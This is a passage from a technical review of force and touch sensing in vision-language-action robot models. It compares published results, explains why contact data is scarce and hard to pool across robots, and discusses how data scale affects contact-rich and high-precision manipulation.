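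The inferred token's advantage doesn't show that robots can do without force sensors. The token can't contain any information about the contact that is missing from the images and robot state. Zhao and colleagues attribute its advantage to filtering out sensor noise and to combining vision, state and force earlier in the network. Inferring force may work well for familiar tasks, where the force follows a regular pattern, but it offers no protection when a key is longer than it looks or something unexpected blocks the hand. Those are the cases where measuring force matters most for safety.

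Where force enters the network also matters, because unfamiliar inputs easily disturb a pretrained model. Yu and colleagues compared several entry points. Their base model succeeded in 45 percent of trials without force input, and in 60 percent when the force token was appended after the vision-language backbone. Their full design reached 80 percent by passing the combined tokens through a "mixture of experts", a set of small networks with a selector that sends each token to one of them. Placing the same kind of module before the backbone reduced success to zero.

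Zhang, Xu and colleagues fed torque into the action generator instead, and found that it should use as few tokens as possible. On a charger-plugging task, compressing the whole torque history into one token gave 16 successes in 20 trials, compared with seven when each past reading had its own token. Adding tokens of noise also lowered performance, which suggests that the number of new inputs was itself a problem. But FACT worked well with 30 history tokens, so the finding does not hold in general.

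### Getting the model to use force

Even a well-placed force input has to compete with images, which supply many more tokens and explain most of what happens in a demonstration. *CRAFT* (2026) addresses this with a curriculum. Early in post-training, a bottleneck restricts information from vision and language so that the network has to use joint torques, and the restriction is loosened later. The method raised success on five contact-rich tasks with more than one base model. In USB insertion, plain π0 kept pushing after it hit the connector, while the curriculum-trained version adjusted its motion and inserted the plug.

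Another approach is to make the network predict contact as well as motion. *VTAM* (Yuan, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses images from a tactile sensor in the fingertip. It is built on a video-generation model instead of a vision-language model, and first learns to predict what the cameras and the tactile sensor will record next. The action generator then also learns to predict three numbers that summarize how the sensor's soft pad shifts sideways and how it expands or contracts. These numbers serve as a rough stand-in for force.

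With the three numbers as an extra target, VTAM picked up a potato chip without breaking it in 90 percent of trials and wiped a board clean in 95 percent. Both rates fell to 10 percent when that target was removed, although the tactile images were still available. When Yuan and colleagues fed tactile features straight into the action generator without training the model to predict tactile data, the robot never succeeded.

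### How quickly force changes the motion

Most VLAs respond to force only when they produce a new action chunk. *FAVLA* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) runs two parts of the model at different speeds. The large backbone processes images slowly and predicts how much the force will soon vary, on a scale from 0 to 1. The smaller action generator runs more often when the prediction is high, each time with the latest force readings. If the maximum is four runs per cycle, a prediction of 0.1 leads to one run and a prediction of 0.6 to three.

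FAVLA is also one of the few studies here to report how hard the robot pressed. When assembling gears, plain π0 reached an average peak force of 12.5 N and FAVLA 7.6 N. For flipping a cardboard box, the figures were 12.8 and 10.9 N. Higher success did not always come with lower force. Adding only the prediction of future force raised success with the gears from 63 to 70 percent, but it also raised the average peak force to 13.6 N. Measuring only success would have missed that increase. Averages also don't show the worst cases, which would matter most to a person standing next to the robot.

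Contact sensing can help even when it is too slow for quick reactions. VTAM received new tactile images only once a second and still succeeded in most trials. Touch may have helped mainly by showing whether the grip or the contact was right before the next stretch of motion. That can be enough for a task such as picking up a chip, but updates once a second are far too slow to soften an unexpected collision.

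### Commanding force directly

All the designs so far output only motion for the robot to carry out. They take force as an input, and some also predict it to help training, but they give the controller no target force. *ForceVLA2* (Li, Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues, 2026) outputs a target wrench along with each movement, and the robot's controller regulates both. The model also receives a short text prompt describing the current stage of the task, and it estimates when to move on to the next.

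ForceVLA2 did especially well on gear assembly, succeeding in 70 percent of trials compared with 20 percent for the best alternative. In another test, the researchers suddenly lowered the base under a bottle as the robot was about to press it. ForceVLA2 followed the bottle down and finished the press, while the models that command only position reacted slowly and lost stable contact.

Li, Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues argue that position commands can control only six of the twelve position and force values at the hand, and that adding force commands brings the model closer to controlling all twelve. But the robot still has to choose between motion and force in each direction, as Hogan pointed out, so it can still freely set only six values. Adding force commands lets the model choose force in the directions where force matters.

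*CR-VLA-Force* (2026) likewise combines predicted forces with a compliant controller, and reports better force tracking and higher success than earlier models. The method depends on demonstrations with precise force control, which are harder to record than ordinary ones. Engineers can check and cap the force target, but if the model sets it too high, the controller will press too hard.

### Why the published gains can't be ranked

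The table gives each team's own results on real robots, with the version without force or touch for comparison.

| Model and source | Contact input | Tasks and trials | Success without | Success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForceVLA, Yu and colleagues | Estimated wrench at the hand | 5 tasks, 10 to 20 trials each | 37.3% | 60.5% |
| TA-VLA, Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Joint torque from motor current | 5 contact-rich tasks, 20 each | 23% | 86% |
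| FAVLA, Li, Tang and colleagues | Wrist sensor | 5 tasks, 20 to 30 each | 43.1% | 88.8% |
| FD-VLA, Zhao and colleagues | Inferred from images and robot state | 3 tasks, 30 each | 23.3% | 61.1% |
| ForceVLA2, Li, Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues | Wrist sensor | 5 tasks, 20 each | 18% | 66% |
| VTAM, Yuan and colleagues | Fingertip images | 3 tasks, 20 to 40 each | 0.8% | 90% |
| FACT, Parés-Morlans and colleagues | Wrist sensor | 5 tasks, 40 each | 39% | 66% |

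The results in the last column can't be used to rank the models across studies, because the teams used different robots, objects, controllers and definitions of success. Even tasks with the same name differ. Plain π0.5 cleaned a whiteboard in 100 percent of trials at Stanford, 45 percent in the *ForceVLA2* experiments and 0 percent in the *VTAM* ones. Yuan and colleagues used a rigid eraser, tilted the board in half the trials, allowed at most five strokes and counted a trial as failed if the board moved.

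The gains aren't comparable either. Five teams have tested ForceVLA, and each measured a different benefit over the same kind of model without force sensing.

| Who ran the test | Success without force | Success with ForceVLA | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Tang and colleagues | 43.1% | 69.6% | 26.5 |
| Yu and colleagues | 37.3% | 60.5% | 23.2 |
| Li, Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues | 18% | 35% | 17 |
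| Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ForceLDM* | 41.1% | 50.7% | 9.6 |
| Parés-Morlans and colleagues | 39% | 40.5% | 1.5 |

Even the ranking of two methods can change from one paper to another. In the *FAVLA* experiments, ForceVLA was the strongest of the earlier designs, ahead of TA-VLA, but in the *ForceLDM* experiments, TA-VLA reached 67.7 percent and ForceVLA 50.7. The two papers have the same joint first authors, Peiyuan Tang and Yao Li. Both used xArm robots, and four of the five tasks have the same names. One difference is that the *FAVLA* team trained only a small set of added weights, while the *ForceLDM* team retrained the whole model. Such choices may affect the ranking as much as how each design handles force.

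Researchers also have more reason and more time to tune their own method than a rival's, which probably inflates the reported performance gap between new and older designs in most of these papers.

In every study, the best version used force or touch during training, and in most of them its lead over the plain model is too large to be chance. But simply appending force readings gives unpredictable results. It raised π0's average by 17 points in Tang and colleagues' experiments and by 3 in Yu and colleagues', and lowered it by a point in the *ForceVLA2* experiments. So force sensing can help a great deal, but a force sensor on the wrist doesn't show that a model responds to force. The noise test is a fairly easy way to check, and a safety assessor could reasonably ask for it.

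### How much of the gap is a lack of data

Most of these models learned each task from only about 50 to 200 demonstrations, but a shortage of data doesn't fully explain their failures, because other changes improved results substantially with the data held fixed. The new noise schedule raised π0.5 from 39 to 56 percent on the same 100 demonstrations per task. A soft controller was enough for erasing a whiteboard, and better stiffness settings alone raised success in Yang and colleagues' trials.

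In simulation, Yuan and colleagues' VTAM averaged 83.4 percent on eight tasks with tactile sensing, using only the demonstrations supplied for those tasks. A rival model, N0-TWAM, reached 84.5 percent after pretraining on more than 30,000 hours of robot data, most of which included touch. A suitable training method can evidently make up for having much less data. But N0-TWAM reached only 65.4 percent with a fifth of its pretraining data, so data volume mattered a lot for that model.

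These comparisons mostly use the same objects in training and testing, which favours clever training methods over broad training data. When Li, Tang and colleagues gave FAVLA a smaller gear than the one in its demonstrations, success fell from 90 to 60 percent and the average peak force rose from 7.6 to 13.6 N. Yuan and colleagues suspect that large tactile datasets help mainly with such unfamiliar cases, rather than by further improving performance on familiar ones. The Stanford team did not test FACT on new objects. A better noise schedule helps a model make fuller use of its demonstrations, but it can't provide information about the feel of a lock that none of them included.

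## Why is contact data scarce and hard to pool across robots?

Force data is harder to pool across robots than motion data, because most large collections of robot data contain no force readings, and a reading from one robot often means something else on another. Pooling has worked well for motion, where π0 learned from more than 10,000 hours of recordings from many robots. Recordings of touch multiplied in 2026 and now total thousands of hours, but few give the force in newtons, and fewer still connect that force to a robot's commands.

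### What the large collections leave out

Open X-Embodiment (2023) and DROID (2024) were early large collections of robot recordings that laboratories could share. *SimpleTouch* (2026) notes that general-purpose models such as OpenVLA, the π family and GR00T N1 work mainly with images, language, and the robot's state and actions, and generally have no built-in input for touch. A developer who wants one has to add it in post-training, often with only about 100 demonstrations per task.

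Video of people is cheaper to collect because it needs no robot. In *T-Rex*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on 22,889 hours of first-person video, with the hand motions converted into robot motions. Such video shows fingers closing round a key, but not how hard they press. *FACT* (2026; not the Stanford model of the same name) gives this gap as the reason for building EgoForce, a dataset of people working by hand that pairs video and hand motion with calibrated force measurements.

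People can also wear or hold the touch sensors. In *Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation*, Han, Peng and colleagues (2026) gathered 4,983 hours of data to train LingBot-Touch, a network that converts readings from different touch sensors into a shared format. About two thirds came from people in touch-sensitive gloves, and the rest from teleoperated robot hands. For *TacClaw-Infinity* (2026), people recorded more than 10,000 hours without a robot, using a handheld gripper with sensors in its fingertips. *FTP-1* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead pools about 3,000 hours from 26 sources, covering both people and robots.

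| Data | Hours without force or touch | Hours with force or touch | Contact information |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 pretraining | More than 10,000 | – | None used by the model |
| T-Rex, Niu and colleagues | 22,889 | 100 | Force and torque at each robot fingertip |
| LingBot-Touch, Han and colleagues | – | 4,983 | Touch, with no force labels |
| *TacClaw-Infinity* | – | More than 10,000 | Touch in a handheld gripper |
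| FTP-1, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues | – | About 3,000 | Touch or force from 21 kinds of sensor |

Touch data is therefore less scarce than it was a year or two ago, and most of the 30,000 hours of robot data used for N0-TWAM included it too. But the number of hours overstates how much contact a dataset contains. Han and colleagues found that most of the sensing points in their recordings register nothing most of the time. The recordings also have no labels for the size of a force, where it acted or when contact began.

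### What robot data with force costs

Operators took ten weeks to record the 100 hours of data for T-Rex. Niu and colleagues wanted variety more than practice at a few tasks, so they combined 207 household objects with 22 basic movements, such as pressing, sliding and twisting. They dropped impossible pairs, such as pouring a solid block, and recorded about 16 demonstrations of each of the remaining 502, for a total of 7,755 episodes. The robot had two hands, each with 22 joints and a touch sensor in every fingertip. The *T-Rex Dataset* page offers 50 of the 100 hours for public use.

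Many datasets with force or touch are much smaller or narrower. In *τ*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) built TacAura from 100 demonstrations each of plug insertion, USB insertion, stamping and whiteboard erasing, all on one type of arm. A version of π0.5 with touch added, trained on this dataset, completed 71 percent of its trials on the four tasks. *PRISM* (2026) covers industrial work with three robots and three types of gripper, and records force and torque at the hand as well as joint torques. The dataset in *OmniVTA* (2026) covers six patterns of contact. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that developers had made public 100 hours of Baihu-VTouch, a dataset that combines vision and touch from several robot bodies.

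Good contact is also hard to demonstrate through a machine. TacAura's operators moved an exoskeleton copy of the robot's arm and watched the touch readings on a display, so they had to judge by eye whether a plug had jammed. Other teams let the operator feel the contact. *FAWAM* (2026) describes a second arm that the operator holds, whose motors reproduce the forces on the robot. Li, Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues used a similar device to collect the data for ForceVLA2. For some tasks in *ForceWAM* (2026), a person guided the robot arm by hand while a sensor at its end recorded the contact.

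Force feedback doesn't always help with collecting demonstrations. Yang and colleagues used it to record 100 demonstrations each of inserting a peg and wiping a whiteboard in about eight person-hours total. When they tried to open a microwave or a door the same way, they almost always triggered the robot's emergency stop. They blamed unintuitive feedback and ended up with no real demonstrations of either task.

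### What 100 hours of touch added

Niu and colleagues trained T-Rex in three stages: first on the human video, then on the 100 hours with touch, and finally on about 100 demonstrations of each test task. Its action generator removes noise in ten steps. One part of the network performs the first six using images, and another performs the last four using touch. The second part repeats its steps up to four times within each action chunk, with fresh touch readings each time. The Stanford team found the late steps important for small corrections.

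The robot then attempted 12 tasks, including moving an egg, opening a padlock and screwing in a light bulb, with 16 trials of each. T-Rex averaged 65 percent. The best alternative, EgoScale, which learned from human video without touch, averaged 35 percent. Plain π0.5 averaged 17 percent, which fell to 6 percent when the researchers simply appended force readings to its input.

These percentages include partial credit, so they are not completion rates. In the light bulb task, for instance, a robot earns 40 of 100 points for picking up the bulb, passing it to the other hand and steadying the socket, before it starts turning the bulb. T-Rex averaged 35 on that task.

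On six of the tasks, the researchers measured what each kind of data contributed. A model with neither the video nor the 100 hours averaged 18 percent. The 100 hours alone raised this to 34, the video alone to 45, and both together to 65. Ordinary video without force data therefore helped more than the touch data, though there was 229 times as much video. Relatively little touch data can evidently help a lot if it is varied and the model already moves well. But the researchers trained and tested T-Rex on the same robot with the same hands, so they did not have to pool data across robots.

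### The same command, a different force

Hand positions are easy to pool. If two laboratories measure from different reference points, software can convert one set of coordinates into the other with

x′ = R·x + p,

where R is a rotation and p a shift. This conversion is exact whatever the hand is touching.

A commanded position can't be converted into a force unless the robot's stiffness is known. Suppose two robot arms are commanded to move to a point 3 mm inside a hard surface. An arm with a stiffness of 0.5 N/mm presses with 1.5 N, and one with a stiffness of 5 N/mm presses with 15 N. The camera images and recorded commands may be nearly identical even though the second arm presses ten times as hard.

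The error is more dangerous when a stiff arm executes commands learned from a soft one. The soft arm needs a command 30 mm inside the surface to push with 15 N, but the same command would produce 150 N on the stiff arm. A model can often identify the robot it is controlling from the images, and it may learn a separate rule for each. But then demonstrations on one arm teach it little about how hard to push with the other.

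Stiffness affects success as well as safety. In Yang and colleagues' controller tests, one model that outputs only positions opened a microwave in 15 percent of trials at the lowest stiffness, 90 percent at the middle setting and 70 percent at the highest. If three laboratories had each run their robot at one of these settings, they would have reported very different success rates for the same model.

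A dataset can get round the problem if it records the force. Software can then work out a command for each new robot:

x_cmd = x + F/K,

where x is the hand's actual position, F the measured force and K the new robot's stiffness. Several earlier methods that Yang and colleagues review represent force as a position offset, like F/K here.

The formula also explains a weakness of gloves and handheld grippers, which record where the hand went but have no commanded position to record. A robot that repeats the recorded path exactly will reach the surface but hardly press on it. The missing offset has to be calculated from the force, which requires readings in newtons that many touch sensors don't provide.

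### Why sensor readings don't line up

Touch sensors differ in how they work and in the number and layout of their sensing points. Some measure how electrical resistance changes under pressure, some detect shifts in a magnetic field as a soft skin deforms, and others, such as GelSight, use a camera. According to Han and colleagues, a model trained on one sensor cannot use readings from another.

Readings from wrist sensors are easier to compare because all of them measure a wrench (force and torque), but the same contact can still produce different readings on different robots. A sideways push of 10 N at the tip of a tool produces a torque of 1.5 N·m at a sensor 150 mm away and 2 N·m at one 200 mm away. A 1 kg gripper also adds about 10 N of weight to the reading, in a direction that changes as the hand turns. Software can correct for both effects if someone has recorded the geometry and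 the weight, but it can't recover the fingers' grip force, which a wrist sensor doesn't measure.

Sampling rates vary too:

| Dataset or study | What it measures | Readings per second |
|---|---|---|
| TacAura, Cheng and colleagues | Deformation of two fingertip pads | 10 |
| *PRISM* | Joint torque | 15 |
| T-Rex, Niu and colleagues | Force and deformation at ten fingertips | 30 |
| *FAWAM* | Wrench at the wrist | 120 |
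| ForceVLA2, Li, Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues | Wrench at the end of the arm | 300 |
| FACT, Parés-Morlans and colleagues | Wrench at the wrist | 400 |

A hand approaching at 50 mm/s moves 5 mm between readings at the slowest of these rates and about 0.1 mm at the fastest. TacAura's sensors produce about 40 images a second, but the researchers reduced every data stream to 10 readings a second so that the streams would line up. Software can discard readings from a fast sensor to match a slow one, but it can't recover what the slow sensor missed.

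Calibration differences also make contact data hard to pool. Niu and colleagues list calibration drift between devices as a limitation of their work, even though all their sensors were of the same type. Researchers also commonly rescale sensor readings before training, and *ForceWAM* fits the scale to the forces in its training data. If the strongest push is 5 N in one laboratory's data and 20 N in another's, rescaling each dataset separately can give both pushes the same value. A model trained on the merged data would then learn to treat them as equal.

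### Sharing touch across sensors

Two of the large 2026 projects got some transfer between sensors despite these differences. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues sort the readings into 24 slots, each for a place on the hand such as the tip of the thumb. The two pads of a simple gripper count as a thumb and an index finger. Each type of sensor has its own small encoder, and a shared network processes the encoders' outputs.

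FTP-1 succeeded in 46.6 percent of trials with two sensors that were absent from its pretraining, compared with 15 percent for the same design without the touch pretraining. The trials covered three contact tasks, with 20 trials each: placing a ring on a peg, inserting a USB connector and wiping a board. Pooled data gave the model a better starting point, but each new sensor still required training a new encoder, and each task required recording 50 to 100 new demonstrations.

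LingBot-Touch, by Han and colleagues, maps every sensing point to a position on a standard fingertip. Its network worked without retraining when used with a new model of magnetic sensor. On 26 tasks with two-armed robots, adding LingBot-Touch to four existing models raised their success rates by 14 to 26 percentage points. Adding raw touch signals instead gave at most about half that gain. Encoders for tactile images, such as VTAM's, may also work across similar sensors.

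This kind of sharing obscures the absolute force, which matters for safety. Han and colleagues make the sensors comparable by dividing each reading by the limits of that sensor's range. A value of 0.5 means half of what the sensor can measure, which might be 5 N on one hand and 20 N on another. The shared format can help a model detect an edge or a change in grip, but an engineer still has to calibrate each hand to enforce a limit in newtons.

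### What transfers from simulation

Simulation avoids the cost of operators and broken parts. Yang and colleagues generated 2,000 demonstrations of a task in about six hours on one graphics card, or more than 300 an hour, while their human operators produced about 25 an hour. A simulator can also provide exact values for every force, but it calculates them from simplified contact models that don't fully match real friction and deformation.

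Their trials suggest that this matters most when the model takes force as an input. ForceVLA wiped the whiteboard in 100 percent of trials after training on real demonstrations, but in 5 percent after training in simulation. On the peg it fell from 15 percent to zero. π0, which has no force input, scored 60 percent on the whiteboard and 30 percent on the peg with either kind of training. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since π0 had a different controller and the simulated datasets were 20 times larger.)

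Yang and colleagues' method, TDC, transfers from simulation because it learns only the direction of force, meaning which way the robot should press, hold firm or give way. For a whiteboard, that direction depends on which way the board faces and barely on how slippery it is. A simulator has the board's exact position, so it can label every demonstration correctly without extra work.

A person still sets the amount of force, rather than the model learning it from data, so an engineer has a number to check. But the method suits tasks where one setting works from start to finish, and it required scanning the real objects and writing a planner for each task. TDC failed in only six of 100 trials, but in four of those it pressed too hard, sometimes because it had misjudged the direction.

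### Why failures and near misses are rarer still

Safety engineers need data on what happens just before a force becomes dangerous and how a robot can back out. Zhang and colleagues say that safety lags behind in VLAs partly because accurate data on contact failures and near misses is scarce. Good demonstrators avoid such events, and causing failures deliberately can break the sensor, the tool or the object. When the force gets too high, an emergency stop often ends the recording at the most informative moment.

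Researchers then remove much of the remaining data. Niu and colleagues deleted episodes with unstable touch readings, extreme joint speeds or abnormal motions caused by teleoperation failures. Even in simulation, where collisions do no physical damage, Yang and colleagues kept only the successful attempts. This filtering makes sense when the aim is to copy good behaviour, but the discarded episodes could have helped train or test a system that detects problems.

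Rare events would be hard to collect even if nobody deleted them. If a dangerous spike in force occurred once in 1,000 attempts, T-Rex's 7,755 episodes would contain about eight across all 502 combinations of object and movement. TacAura's 400 demonstrations would have a two-in-three chance of containing none.

Near misses are easy to overlook because they usually count as successes. If a plug goes in after a brief 60 N force spike, the episode looks fine on video. Researchers could search old recordings for such spikes if the recordings included force readings taken often enough. A spike lasting 20 milliseconds has about a one-in-five chance of appearing in data recorded 10 times a second.

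There is good evidence that models can learn from bad attempts if someone labels them. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained a model on failed demonstrations and recordings of earlier models, each labelled with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. On laundry folding, adding lower-quality data kept improving the model with these labels, but could make it worse without them. Their examples of mistakes are failing to grasp an object and doing the wrong step. A similar label for excessive force would need force readings, which π0.7 doesn't use.

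### Folding shirts on an unfamiliar arm

π0.7 also provides the strongest evidence that skills can move between robots. Ai and colleagues had collected most of their folding data on light two-armed robots, and none on a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer, much heavier and harder to operate precisely. π0.7 still folded shirts on the industrial arms in 80 percent of trials. Ten expert operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded in 80.6 percent.

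π0.7 adapted its grip to the industrial arms instead of replaying old motions. Operators of the light robots often tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table before lifting it, but on the industrial arms the model gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the arms' shape better. Ai and colleagues point out that developers could therefore collect data on cheap, light robots and use it on strong industrial ones.

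For safety, transfer from light arms to heavy ones needs the most care. π0.7 receives camera images and joint positions, and a simple controller moves the arms towards the positions it outputs. This works for folding because cloth gives way, and a gripper that presses somewhat too hard on the table can still fold the shirt. The success rate therefore wouldn't show whether the heavy arms pressed harder than the light ones had.

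π0.7 also performed tasks that involve more contact. It peeled vegetables without extra training for the task, and it pressed down the plunger of a French press and wiped headphones even though nobody had collected robot data for either. So experience from other tasks can help with contact too, at least where a fairly wide range of forces works. Ai and colleagues measured success and progress on these tasks, not force. A task with a strict force limit, such as handling a key that bends at 20 N, would be a harder test.

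## How far does more data close the gap?

Adding data reliably increases the number of tasks a robot can do and the places where it can do them. Making a robot more precise takes far more data. In the most direct study so far, halving the clearance around a peg increased the number of demonstrations needed for 90 percent success by an estimated factor of 130. The evidence on tasks and places comes mostly from real robots, while the evidence on precision comes mostly from simulation. Almost all of this evidence consists of success counts or measurements of motion error, so it shows only indirectly whether more data teaches a robot how hard to press.

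A scaling law is a regular relation between the amount of data and performance, usually a power law, in which each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same fraction. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cites an analysis of 327 papers in which Sartor and Thompson found this pattern for robot learning in general. The survey adds that controlled studies remain rare and that precision imposes "a different kind of limit".

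### More tasks in more places

The broadest test is *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), from the research team at AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker. Like a standard VLA, its model turns images and an instruction into motion. It is a "world-action model" because it first predicts how the scene should look a moment later, then computes the motion that would produce that scene.

The team trained four versions on 300, 1,200, 5,000 and 30,000 hours of labelled demonstrations. Each version attempted 100 short tasks ten times each, in rooms and with objects absent from its training, and without extra training for any task. On the robot that had supplied more than half of the data, the success rate rose from 17.1 to 22.6, 27.3 and 44.1 percent. On a second robot, which had supplied less than 2 percent of the data, it rose from 13.4 to 31.1 percent.

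Even the smallest version was trained on much more than 300 hours of data, because all four started from components that the team had already pretrained on 39,000 hours of video with instructions and 32,000 hours of robot motion. The comparison therefore measures what more labelled demonstrations add to a model that is already extensively pretrained.

The 100 tasks cover 20 skills, from picking, stacking and pouring to wiping and inserting. Some of them depend on regulating force, and their results vary widely. These are the figures for the first robot:

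| Task | Success with 300 hours | Success with 30,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Put an apple into a container | 100% | 100% |
| Pick up toothpaste | 0% | 80% |
| Wipe a plate with a rag | 20% | 70% |
| Take the cap off a pen | 0% | 80% |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | 0% | 30% |
| Press a stapler | 0% | 30% |
| Push a plug into a power strip | 0% | 0% |
| Pull a charger out of a power strip | 0% | 0% |
| Unzip a pencil case | 0% | 0% |

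More data can help robots even with tasks that involve contact. Wiping, which works over a fairly wide range of pressures, was among the skills that improved most. Inserting the plug requires lining it up and then pushing it in against friction, and neither robot managed it even with 30,000 hours of data. Ten failures in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 25 percent, but even that would be too low for use in a factory or household.

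Some skills fail partly because they hardly appear in the data. The three zip tasks failed in all 240 trials across both robots and all four versions, and the collection held only 16.4 hours of zips. Wiping had 824 hours and reached 76.7 percent, while sweeping, a similar motion, had 65 hours and reached 3.3 percent. Across 19 skills, those with ten times as many hours had about seven times the odds of success. If that held for a single skill, ten times the data would raise a 10 percent success rate to about 44 percent. But the skills with the most hours may also be easier, so this estimate is probably too optimistic for zips and plugs.

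Xiaomi's researchers found a similar overall trend. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a VLA pretrained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings from handheld grippers, but computing costs limited the controlled comparison to about 20,000 of those hours. Without those 20,000 hours, the model succeeded in 26 percent of trials in unfamiliar homes. Its success rate rose to 53 percent with an eighth of them, 69 percent with half and 75 percent with all of them.

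Xiaomi's four test tasks were putting away shoes, packing a bag, tidying a table, and tidying a sofa. The shoe task, which Xiaomi calls contact-rich, gained the most, from 0 to 75 percent. But shoes bend and don't need to fit anywhere exactly, and none of the four tasks clearly requires the robot to keep its force within a narrow range.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, increased the pretraining data for their model, LingBot-VLA, from 3,000 to 20,000 hours and tested it on 25 tasks. Its success rate started low but kept rising, with no sign of levelling off. On a full set of 100 tasks, after training on 130 further demonstrations of each, their best version averaged about 17 percent success, compared with 13 percent for π0.5.

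Operators recorded the additional demonstrations under instructions to keep the robot's hand clear of work surfaces and to slow down when touching objects. These rules are sensible for protecting equipment, but data collected under them contains few examples of hard or mistaken contact, no matter how many hours are recorded.

### Human video and the syringe

In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) make the best case for learning force-dependent tasks from motion data alone. They pretrained a VLA on first-person video of people working with their hands, converted into wrist and finger motions, and then trained it on up to 100 robot demonstrations of each test task. The robot, which had two hands with 22 joints each, rolled up shirts, sorted cards, used tongs, unscrewed bottle caps and moved liquid with a syringe.

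At least two of the five tasks, removing a bottle cap and using a syringe, require the robot to control its force. Fingers that grip a cap too lightly slip, and a syringe plunger moves only when the push overcomes its friction. As the amount of training video increased from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, the average score across the five tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.71. The scores include partial credit, so a robot that grasps a bottle and turns the cap three times without removing it earns 0.6.

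Zheng and colleagues also measured how well the model predicted human hand motions it had not seen. They fitted the error with

L = 0.024 − 0.003·ln(D),

where D is the amount of video. They give D in hours, but then the error would become negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, and each doubling removes about 0.002. The line can't continue forever, since it would reach zero at about 3 million hours.

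The detail of the motion data mattered as well as the quantity. When pretraining included wrist motions but not finger motions, the robot often held tools too weakly. So recordings of finger motion carry some information about grip, even though they contain no forces. For example, a demonstrator's fingers close further on a soft object than on a hard one, and a model can copy that without any data on the force involved.

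### Half a million hours

The largest datasets belong to companies. In Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, the company described a model trained on 270,000 hours of real manipulation and said it was adding 10,000 hours a week. It reported a power law,

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α,

where L is the error in predicting the next action after training on a task, D is the amount of pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants fitted for each set of tasks. More pretraining also raised success on real robots.

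Generalist AI found that models with a billion parameters soon stopped improving with more data, while those with six or seven billion continued to improve. It also found that the quality and variety of the data mattered more than its volume.

Its next model, GEN-1, followed in April 2026 with more than half a million hours, recorded by people wearing low-cost devices. The pretraining data contained no robot recordings at all, and each task then needed only about an hour of robot data. Generalist AI compared three models on three tasks:

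| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

GEN-1 also packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without help, and it folded a box in about 12 seconds, nearly three times as fast as earlier models. A system this reliable is useful, and a year earlier few general-purpose robot models came close to it. (How much a long run of successes proves about safety is a separate matter.)

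More data can't be the only cause of the improvement. The dataset roughly doubled between the two models, while the average failure rate on the three tasks fell from 36 percent to 1 percent. No scaling study reviewed here found close to a 36-fold drop in failures from one doubling. Generalist AI credits several changes, including better pretraining methods, human guidance and reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves by trying a task and being rewarded when it succeeds.

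Generalist AI chose tasks on which GEN-1 does well, and says that other tasks it attempted fell short of 99 percent success. Packing blocks is repeated pick-and-place. Folding cardboard and fitting a phone into a case involve sustained contact, but both usually tolerate a fairly wide range of force. The company reports success and speed for these tasks but does not report force.

### More hours of touch

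If ordinary recordings lack force data, adding hours of touch data might help more than adding hours of video, as several results from autumn 2026 suggest. In *TouchScale* (2026), adding 500 hours of human vision and touch data between pretraining and the final training raised success on four contact-rich tasks from 22.5 to 57.5 percent. More of this data generally gave better results.

*Spark-0* (2026) separates the effect of touch from the effect of extra hours. On one benchmark, a version trained on 1,000 hours of recordings with the touch readings removed succeeded in 52 percent of trials. Keeping the touch readings for 100 of those hours raised success to 59 percent, and keeping them for all 1,000 raised it to 72 percent. The robot had no touch sensing during these trials, so touch in the training data improved what the model could do by sight. *FACT*, which presents a human-to-robot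 model and compares 100 to 2,000 hours of human data, likewise concludes that recorded forces were what made human demonstrations so useful to a robot.

Touch data from one sensor can also partly replace data from another. Han and colleagues first trained a network on 228 hours of recordings from magnetic sensors, then added recordings from two other kinds of sensor to make 1,000 hours. Its average error in estimating force from magnetic readings fell from 4.34 to 2.52 N, which is still too large for enforcing a limit of 5 N. For camera-based sensors, however, the added data raised the error in locating the contact from 0.41 to 0.68 mm.

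### What a tighter fit costs

All these studies measure how many more things a robot can do with more data. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead measured how much more data a robot needs to do one thing more precisely. In a simulator, they had a robot arm put a square peg into a square hole and varied the clearance from 4 to 10 mm. A program with access to the exact position of every object produced the demonstrations. For each clearance, the researchers trained the same kind of network on different numbers of demonstrations and tested it in batches of 100 attempts.

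They found that the number of demonstrations needed for a given success rate follows

log N = m/(P − c) + n,

where N is the number of demonstrations, P is the clearance in millimetres, and m and n are constants fitted for that success rate. The last constant, c, is the system's limit. As the clearance approaches c, the fraction grows without bound, and so does the amount of data.

For 90 percent success the fitted values are m = 28.62, n = 7.42 and c = 2.35 mm. Xu and colleagues don't state the base of the logarithm, but their two sets of fitted constants agree only if it is 2. At a clearance of 10 mm, P − c is 7.65, so the logarithm is 28.62/7.65 + 7.42 = 11.16, and 2^11.16 is about 2,300 demonstrations. The same calculation for other clearances and success rates gives:

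| Clearance | 50% success | 70% success | 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 | 730 | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 710 | 1,700 | 12,000 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 | 9,400 | 305,000 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | 100,000 | 29 million |

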